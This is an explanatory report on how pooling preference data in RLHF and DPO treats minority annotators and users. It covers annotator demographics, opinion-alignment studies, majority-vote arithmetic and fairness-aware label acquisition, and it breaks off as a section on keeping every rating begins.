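# Minority groups in pooled preference data, and fairness criteria for AI alignment

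## What is preference data, and who counts as a minority in it?

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train their models on it to produce answers people like. An *annotator* is a person who makes these judgements for training or testing. A *preference pair* is one prompt with two answers and a record of which one an annotator preferred. Developers usually *pool* the pairs, combining judgements from different people into one dataset or one label without keeping track of who gave them. This does little harm where people agree, but where they disagree, a single model has to serve people who want different answers, and those with fewer votes tend not to get the answers they want. Researchers have proposed several criteria for treating such people fairly,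 some of which conflict.

Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People and AI models also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The winning answer need not be correct, only better than the one it is compared with.

### One preference pair, from annotator to policy

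MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, includes the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Four annotators compared the two answers, and each could mark one as slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this pair in *Diverging Preferences* to illustrate disagreement over length. Suppose that three of the four annotators chose the short answer and one chose the long one.

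The developer now has to turn four votes into training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the standard practice is to take a majority vote and enter the pair in the dataset once, with the short answer as the winner. The alternative is to enter each vote as a separate example. The training data usually doesn't record how strongly annotators felt. Lambert notes that some early projects had annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training.

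Often only one person labels a comparison, so the data can't show whether others would disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became a standard reference. The team hired about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labelled by just one contractor each. The team first tuned a language model on answers the contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one person's taste can quickly shape much of the data. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they trained the language model to score well on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human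 labels.

This sequence is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Its first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons and connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d),\qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The score of an answer is $r(x,y)$, and $d$ is the first answer's lead over the second. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

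The formula has symbols for the prompt and the answer, but none for the person judging. So if three people always choose the short answer and a fourth never does, the result looks exactly the same as if all four chose it three-quarters of the time.

To fit the scores, a developer minimises the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

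$D$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose (the winner), $y_l$ is the other answer (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the winners have much higher scores than the losers. If the dataset includes all four necklace votes separately, the loss on them is lowest when the short answer leads by $\ln 3$, about 1.1 points, because that lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. If it includes only the majority label, the fourth annotator's vote is discarded, and the loss on this pair keeps falling as the lead grows.

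The last step changes the *policy*, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. The RLHF objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and the first term is the average score of its answers. Training starts from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when the two are identical. The second term therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and the weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was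 trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives only the two necklace answers, each half the time, and the short one scores 1.1 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the short answer 75% of the time, which matches the vote. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favor of the short answer become $3^{10}$ to 1, so the policy almost never gives the long one. How much a minority loses from pooling therefore depends partly on the training setting $\beta$.

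*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, solves this last equation for the score, which becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels in the difference between them. Call the part with the logarithm $s_\pi(x,y)$: it measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. Putting it into the reward-model loss in place of the score gives a loss that depends only on the policy,

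$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

so a developer can train the policy on preference pairs directly and never build a reward model. DPO in this form keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and with it the missing symbol for the person.

Developers have added to this recipe since 2022. Preference training is now one of several stages, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. AI models also supply many of the judgements that people used to make. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. An AI judge belongs to no group of annotators, so where its labels replace human ones, counting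 annotators reveals less about whose preferences the data reflects.

### Four meanings of "minority"

Writers on preference data use "minority" for at least four things, often without saying which.

A group may be small *in the data*, which is the only sense of "small" that enters the training formulas. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's weight as $\eta(u)$, the probability that the feedback on a given pair comes from group $u$. A group's census size or history of discrimination affects $\eta(u)$ only if it changes who gives feedback. A group's share of the data can also differ from its share of the annotators, because one contractor who labels a thousand pairs carries as much weight in the loss as a hundred who label ten each. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in preference learning, describes dominance by high-volume annotators as a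 pattern in RLHF.

A minority can be a group that is small *in the population*, which is the everyday meaning, or one that has *less social power*, which is closer to how sociologists use the word. Under apartheid, Black South Africans were most of the population but a minority in the second sense, while white South Africans were a minority only in the first. According to *Who Are Minorities?*, a page from the United Nations System Staff College, states have never agreed on a definition in international law, although the groups they recognise are typically non-dominant in economic, political, social or cultural life.

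Finally, a minority may be a cluster of people with *unusual preferences*, regardless of their demographics. Chakraborty and colleagues constructed one from film reviews. Their majority preferred positive sentiment regardless of length, while their minority preferred concise text regardless of sentiment. Such a cluster need not match any demographic category and can include people of every age, country and income, so a developer who gives more weight to a demographic group will help the cluster only to the extent that the two overlap.

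Real data can pull these meanings apart. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, took answers to an international opinion survey from five countries and turned them into preference pairs. The option most popular in a country became the winner, and a randomly chosen other option became the loser. The sizes of the five sets were:

| Country | Data points | Share of the total |
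|---|---|---|
| Japan | 712 | 28% |
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% |
| India | 376 | 15% |
| China | 309 | 12% |

India and China are by far the most populous of the five countries but have the least data. China has more than ten times as many people as Japan but less than half as many data points. The same pairs also leave out minorities within each country, because only the most popular option in each country can win. Even in Japan, the best-represented country, the choice of a respondent who disagreed with most of the others never appears as the winner.

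The group that a model serves worst need not be small in any of these ways. In the same experiment, the model did worst on groups 2 and 5. If the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the largest set. Other countries' preferences had little chance to override theirs, because each prompt named the country whose opinion it asked for, so the model could answer differently for each. The model already did worse on these two groups before preference training, which the researchers attribute to the underlying language model, Google's Gemma-2B.

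A simulation in the same paper supports the point and does not depend on how the countries were numbered. Ramesh and colleagues made two groups of equal size whose answers followed different patterns, so that one group's preferences were harder to learn. The worse-off group had a higher loss under ordinary DPO than under a method designed to protect it. Reweighting by group size could not help, since the sizes were already equal.

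These distinctions matter because they call for different remedies. Recruiting more annotators helps a group whose share of the data is below its share of the population. It doesn't help a group that makes up 3% of both the population and the annotators, because that group still loses every vote in which the others are united against it. Nor does it help a large group whose preferences are hard for the model to predict. Here, *minority group* means a group with a small share of the annotators or the data, whether it is defined by demography or shared preferences. The *worst-served group* is the one with the lowest utility or the highest loss under a given model, whatever its size.

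### Judging answers, using the model, being written about

Members of a group can also relate to a language model as annotators who judge its answers, as users of the finished model, or as people its answers describe. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of OpenAI's models, illustrates the difference between the last two roles. In its example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help her write a reference letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards Lakisha, the user, *first-person fairness*. Emily doesn't use the chatbot, but the letter may decide whether she gets the job. Fairness towards people whom an AI system ranks or assesses, such as loan applicants, is *third-person fairness*, which was the subject of most earlier work on fair algorithms.

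Emily and Lakisha may have had no part in training the model. Contract annotators may have compared similar letters months earlier and preferred, for example, the warmer one. Lakisha might also be pleased with the model's letter, even though it contains a stereotype that counts against Emily. A developer who checks only whether annotators and users are satisfied would miss the stereotype.

Annotators and users can be different people, though they are easy to confuse. The Stanford chapter puts them in one category, direct users who interact with the system and provide preference data, and lists affected parties, designers and society at large separately. This category fits the chapter's example of an assistant for peer reviewers that learns from the reviews they have written, and chatbots that show a user two answers and ask which is better. It does not fit InstructGPT, where customers sent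 the prompts and hired contractors judged the answers without seeing the customers' context. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the customer wanted. Under that arrangement, a group can be numerous among the users and almost absent among the annotators. People who will never need the answers then decide what the group's members get.

Minority annotators can also help protect members of their group as people written about. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, a developer might give more weight to annotators who belong to it. The developer would need to know which annotators belong to the group and have their judgements on the relevant prompts. A dataset with one anonymous label per comparison meets neither condition. Most proposals for fairer preference training, and most of the rest of this report, concern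 people as annotators and users. People written about come up again mainly in the discussion of whether a model's errors should be equal across groups.

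## Who supplies preference data, and whose views do trained models reflect?

Of the roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, 19 answered OpenAI's demographic survey. About 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a degree. With so few replies, each person shifts the figures by about 5 percentage points. OpenAI chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial labelling task, so people whose judgement differed much from the researchers' were less likely to be hired, whatever their nationality or age.

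*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compared several other early pools, which were narrow in other ways. The 28 people who gave more than 80% of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant all lived in the United States, and the 533 who gave details about themselves to the team behind DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot all lived in the United Kingdom.

Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to widen the pool of people who supply preference data. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants. Each filled in a survey about their background and values, and most then held about six conversations with a selection of 21 language models, scoring the answers from 1 to 100. The American and British samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on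 age, gender and ethnicity. Still, 65% of all participants were White, and almost half lived in the US or the UK. Only 31 described themselves as Muslim and five as Hindu, too few to show what either group prefers. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study models tailored to individual users.

Meta released a larger collection, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

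| | InstructGPT (2022) | PRISM (2023) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 40 (19 surveyed) | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Most common countries | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% | US 26%, UK 23%, South Africa 6% | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19% |
| Men | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 50% | 56% |
| Completed higher education | 89% | 59% | 78% |

Meta asked its recruitment firm for annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, education and ethnicity, but did not get them. Education was the hardest trait to balance. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the labelling software and needed help over live video calls. All annotators needed some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the annotators' explanations.

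The team then ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. This barely changed the mix of education and political views among the American annotators. In the subset, 77% of them had completed higher education, the same as before, and left-leaning annotators outnumbered right-leaning ones by 34% to 15%, compared with 33% to 17% in the full American sample. A dataset that matches the census on some traits can therefore still under-represent groups defined by other traits.

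### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US. Participants had to be able to read English. Each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

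OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec as a result and rejected or postponed others. It drew its proposals from preferences that participants shared and left disagreements for later research. So a view held by 5% of participants could appear in the published data without becoming a proposal. In a follow-up based on the same prompts, OpenAI asked people to rate six criteria for a good answer and let them add their own. Nobody else saw the added criteria, so the data can't show whether an unusual one was unpopular or would have won support.

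Earlier public-input projects had similar limits. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered opinions through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and turned them into written principles for training a model. OpenAI also funded outside teams to try ways of consulting the public. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with greater approval of how models behave.

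These exercises concern written rules and don't reveal who labels the preference pairs used to train current models. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that most or all developers were opaque about data labour. The average transparency score the following year was only 40 out of 100, a drop that Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls significant. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added new indicators, so the two years are not strictly comparable, and the score covers far more than annotation. But without counts of annotators and of the comparisons each one made, an outsider cannot work out any group's share of the training data.

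### Whose opinions the models reproduce

Researchers can still test whose views the finished models reflect. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They put the questions to nine language models and compared the probabilities each model gave the choices with the answers of 60 demographic groups. On average, the models' opinions were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change are from each other. People over 65 and widowed people were among the worst represented. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only a little closer to that group's.

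Models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans, while models without such training were closer to moderates and people on lower incomes. Feedback training also narrowed the range of answers. For example, one OpenAI model gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the test to reward models, where annotators' choices first enter RLHF. Elle took seven publicly available reward models, had each score every possible answer to 493 OpinionQA questions, and converted the scores into probabilities. The measure of alignment between a model and a group is

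$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{WD}\big(D_M(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

For each question $q$ in the set $Q$, $D_M$ is the model's distribution over the answers, $D_G$ is the group's, and $N$ is the number of choices. The Wasserstein distance, WD, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The score can be high despite real disagreement. For example, a model that always picks the first of four choices scores 0.83 against a group split evenly between the first and second.

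The groups ranked in a similar order, from best to worst matched, across the seven reward models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Within categories, agreement was strongest for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.8), weaker for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.3), and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05). The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. They did worse on some religious groups and on people with more extreme political views.

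Under the RLHF objective, the trained policy depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Elle therefore overstates the case in arguing that the order matters more than the scores because reward models that rank answers identically would train a language model to the same result. Two reward models can also put the *groups* in the same order while disagreeing about many individual answers. The differences between groups were smaller than those between reward models, whose alignment with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

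A consistent order could also arise because a reward model that gives all the answers similar scores will best match the groups that are most divided among themselves. *Questioning the survey responses of large language models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found this pattern in language models. After correction for the order of the choices, the models answered almost at random and seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were spread most evenly. The same effect may explain part of the order shared by Elle's reward models, in which case a group's high rank would not be evidence that a model had learned its opinions.

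### People vary more than models

Zhang and colleagues tested everyday requests, such as for a wedding toast or productivity tips, because most people don't ask chatbots survey questions about politics. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four answers to each. One answer was a language model's default reply, and the other three differed in the values they expressed.

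Most of the prompts tested two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from *traditional* values, such as religion and deference to authority, to *secular-rational* ones. The other is from *survival* values, which stress economic and physical security, to *self-expression*. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each person. They then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales.

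People's scores centred on the middle of both scales, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression, and spread widely in all directions. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

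Some of the variation among people must be noise. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on each was based on about seven choices, so even someone choosing at random would often score well away from the middle. But noise can't explain why the models clustered in one corner while the average person was near the centre.

The spread of scores looked similar in all five countries, so for everyday requests the main differences were between people in the same country. An annotator pool balanced by country would not necessarily capture these differences.

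### Did the annotators cause the skew?

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups favoured by OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the young, educated contractors behind InstructGPT. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the skew in the annotator pool caused the skew in the models. The match is also loose, because only 17% of the surveyed contractors were American, while OpinionQA compares models only with American groups.

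OpenAI's researchers also shaped InstructGPT by writing the annotators' instructions and settling borderline cases in a shared chat. The prompts came largely from customers, whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. The underlying model, trained on internet text, also had leanings of its own. In the five-country opinion experiment in the previous section, too, the model served two groups worse even before preference training. Annotators may also hide their own views. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers in insecure jobs who give the answers they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay.

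To check its contractors' influence, OpenAI split them into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data, so swapping some contractors for others would probably have changed little. But all five groups came from the same screened pool, so the test doesn't measure the effect of using a different population.

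In a more informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the annotator the same and varied the answers it chose between. The annotator was GPT-4o, instructed always to choose the answer closer to one value, such as "traditional", which is the most extreme skew possible. If annotators' preferences were enough to determine the result, a model trained on these labels should have moved sharply towards that value.

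It mostly did not. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to be closer to the target value after DPO training than before. A score of 50% means no change.

| Target value | Answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
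| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The answers in the first two columns were sampled independently, as is usual for preference pairs. The second column used PRISM's own 21 models. Independent samples tend to be alike. When the researchers drew four from one model, a traditional answer appeared only 15% of the time on average. For the last column, they used a method they call *negatively correlated sampling*, asking a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%.

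In one of their examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers are secular, a religious annotator has to choose one of them, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply. Recruiting more religious annotators would only add more such records.

The opposite experiment holds the options fixed and changes the people who choose. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with PRISM's American sample. They repeatedly drew panels of 100 people at random, selected the language model each panel rated highest on average, and calculated how satisfied everyone would be if they had to use it. The panel's composition affected who benefited. All-male panels chose worse models for the population than representative panels did. All-White panels chose models that raised the average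 rating across the population but left non-White people worse off, a loss the average alone would have hidden.

No choice of model satisfied everyone, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a given person's favourite when shown with three others. But the panels chose among finished models. It is still unknown how much the same change of annotators would alter a model during training, because nobody has retrained a large commercial model with a different population of annotators and everything else unchanged.

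### When a model replaces the annotator

AI-generated labels add another source of skew. A model can cheaply produce labels for groups that are hard to recruit by predicting what a person with a given profile would prefer, but its predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. Kirk and colleagues encountered a small example when they used GPT-4 to sort participants' descriptions of their own ethnicity. It classified people who had written "american" as White, and two researchers had to check the labels by hand. Munir and colleagues found that human annotators increasingly check labels a model has already suggested, and that they tend to accept a plausible suggestion instead of working out their own answer. A person's approval of an AI label is therefore weaker evidence than a judgement someone made independently.

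If a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons, it has to decide whose preferences to ask about. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a method for this, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, or WAPA. It starts with an AI-generated label for every comparison and replaces a limited number with the person's real choice. For person $i$, with $M$ comparisons, the quality of the labels is

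$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{not asked}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\big]$$

Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first answer in comparison $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if they do and 0 if not. Comparisons on which the developer has asked the person add no error. WAPA then chooses which labels to buy so as to maximise

$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

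for a non-zero $\rho$ of at most 1. The weight $w_i$ lets a developer favour a chosen group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. With $\rho = 1$ and equal weights, WAPA maximises average label quality. Lower values of $\rho$ give priority to people whose labels are poor, and if $\rho$ is low enough the result is the allocation that does best for the worst-off person. Ding and colleagues call $J$ social welfare, but it measures the accuracy of training labels and not how much anyone likes the finished model's answers.

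The main fairness setting uses $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which makes the value of a small improvement proportional to $w_i(U_i+0.5)^{-6}$. The same improvement therefore counts about four times as much for a person whose labels have a quality of 0.6 as for one whose labels have a quality of 0.9. The setting also doubles the weight of a chosen group, but a badly represented person outside the group can still take priority over a well-represented member.

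The developer doesn't know in advance which AI labels are wrong, so WAPA estimates this by having three larger models predict the same choices. Where their average differs from the first model's estimate, the label is more likely to be wrong and worth replacing. The algorithm buys the replacement label with the largest estimated gain in $J$, updates that person's $U_i$, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice gives the highest possible *estimated* $J$.

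They tested a budget of 20% of all comparisons. After DPO training on the mixed labels, the policy recovered 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on the correct labels. For example, if those two policies scored 70 and 80, recovering 80% of the gap would mean a score of 78. WAPA also did better than choosing comparisons at random or by how uncertain the first model was about them.

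No people supplied labels during these experiments. The policies trained on *personas*, invented user profiles with artificially generated preferences, and the "human" labels were the preferences already assigned to those personas. The experiments also used real opinion data from OpinionQA, but only to test which labels WAPA would select, not to train a policy. The group given double weight was a random 10% of the personas, so its members had no particular preferences in common, unlike most minorities that a developer would want to protect.

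WAPA could also miss models' errors about real minorities. Suppose all four models are 90% sure a person prefers the secular reply, but the person would choose the religious one. The true squared error is 0.81, but because the models agree, WAPA estimates it at 0.09 and will probably use its budget elsewhere. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns the estimated $J$ and does not require the estimates to be accurate. The people most at risk are those whom all the models misjudge in the same way, and the narrow range of values in the 21 models' answers suggests that such shared errors are likely.

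## When annotators disagree, is the minority answer an error?

Sometimes it is. An annotator who flags a response as offensive when four others do not may have misread it, misunderstood the instructions or clicked the wrong button. But the annotator may also belong to a group that the response insults. Developers usually combine judgements by counting only how many people gave each one, which treats all of these cases alike.

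Most research on this question uses ratings of single answers or posts for toxicity, safety or hate speech, rather than preference pairs. The arithmetic is the same for a pair in which the minority and majority prefer different answers.

### What happens to the judgements of a 20% minority

Suppose that 20% of a large annotator pool would flag a certain answer as offensive and nobody else would. A developer shows it to five annotators chosen at random and takes a majority vote. The flag wins only if at least three of the five belong to the group:

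$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

So the flag wins about 5.8% of the time, not 20%. Two-thirds of panels include at least one member of the group, which means that the developer usually collects the objection and then discards it. Larger panels make this worse for any group below half of the pool:

| Group's share of the pool | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 11 annotators |
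|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Majority vote is popular because, by the same calculation, it removes most random mistakes. If nobody really objects to the answer but each annotator marks an objection by mistake 20% of the time, a panel of five cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%, and a panel of eleven cuts it to 1.2%. Majority vote also removes real objections at the same rate when they are equally common.

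Averaging ratings counts a minority's objection but hides how strong it was. If four people rate an answer 1 out of 5 for offensiveness and one rates it 5, the mean is 1.8. Four 2s and a 1 also average 1.8, so a developer who sees only the mean can't tell one person's strong objection from mild unease among several.

Some developers instead apply an agreement filter, keeping only the answers on which all annotators agree. In the example, a third of the panels are unanimous, and in 99.9% of those everyone says the answer is fine. The filter removes most of the evidence that anyone objected.

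A developer can also remove annotators who often disagree with the majority. Suppose the group differs from everyone else on a quarter of answers. With panels of five, its members match the majority label about 80% of the time, and the other annotators match it about 99% of the time. A rule that dismisses anyone below 90% would eventually dismiss the whole group, even though every member answered honestly, and the flag would never again be the majority label. OpenAI applied a similar test before work began, when it screened contractors by how often they agreed with its researchers.

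Standard agreement scores encourage such removals because, as Munir and colleagues point out, a high score requires removing the people or labels that diverge. A result can also score highly and still be useless. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and focused so closely on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* shared a category with the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

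Outsiders often can't tell how much a developer's annotators disagreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which gave no figure for agreement between annotators.

### Does disagreement follow group lines?

To tell whether a minority answer is an error, researchers need many ratings of each item and information about the raters. DICES, a 2023 dataset from Aroyo and colleagues, has both. It contains 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. The same 123 annotators judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe, and the dataset records their gender, age, education and ethnicity. According to Jafari and colleagues, annotators' demographics predicted much of the disagreement.

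Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used these ratings to find out what the groups disagreed about. They had a language model mark which concepts appeared in each conversation, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". For each demographic group, they then fitted a short list of rules to the group's majority vote. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation counts as unsafe if it matches any rule. Comparing two groups' lists shows where their standards differ.

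To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o label data, once with instructions to treat weapons as safe and once with instructions to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered the difference. On labels from five language models, such rules correctly predicted 71–83% of new labels.

In one DICES conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. College-educated annotators called the reply unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less called it safe.

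Oesterling and colleagues then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to all annotators' majority vote. Most groups had rules of their own that matched conversations the group had flagged but the overall majority had labelled safe. Training a model on the majority labels would leave out these groups' objections. The groups whose own rules explained the least of their disagreement with the majority were Generation Z, women, White people and people with a college degree, each the largest group in its category.

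Some of this pattern follows from group size. The largest group supplies the most votes, so the overall result will tend to resemble that group's result. A small group's vote is also noisier, so it would sometimes differ from the overall vote even if everyone shared the same standard.

The method's rules can also only mark a conversation as unsafe, never as safe, so the comparison can't reveal a group that accepts something the majority flags. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's list. That would help groups that want more conversations flagged, but not people who find the majority too strict, such as those who want frank answers about drugs.

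Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, analysed HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues infer that people draw the line between the two in different places.

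They also found evidence that the disagreements did not come from careless reading. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive had highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label.

HateXplain has no information about who the annotators were, so it can't show that their disagreement follows group lines. The 43% figure is also less striking than it seems, because if disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, up to a third would still be between hateful and offensive.

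### What happens when a developer keeps every rating

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the way disagreement among raters is handled affects a trained model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a language model without safety training, so some were hostile.

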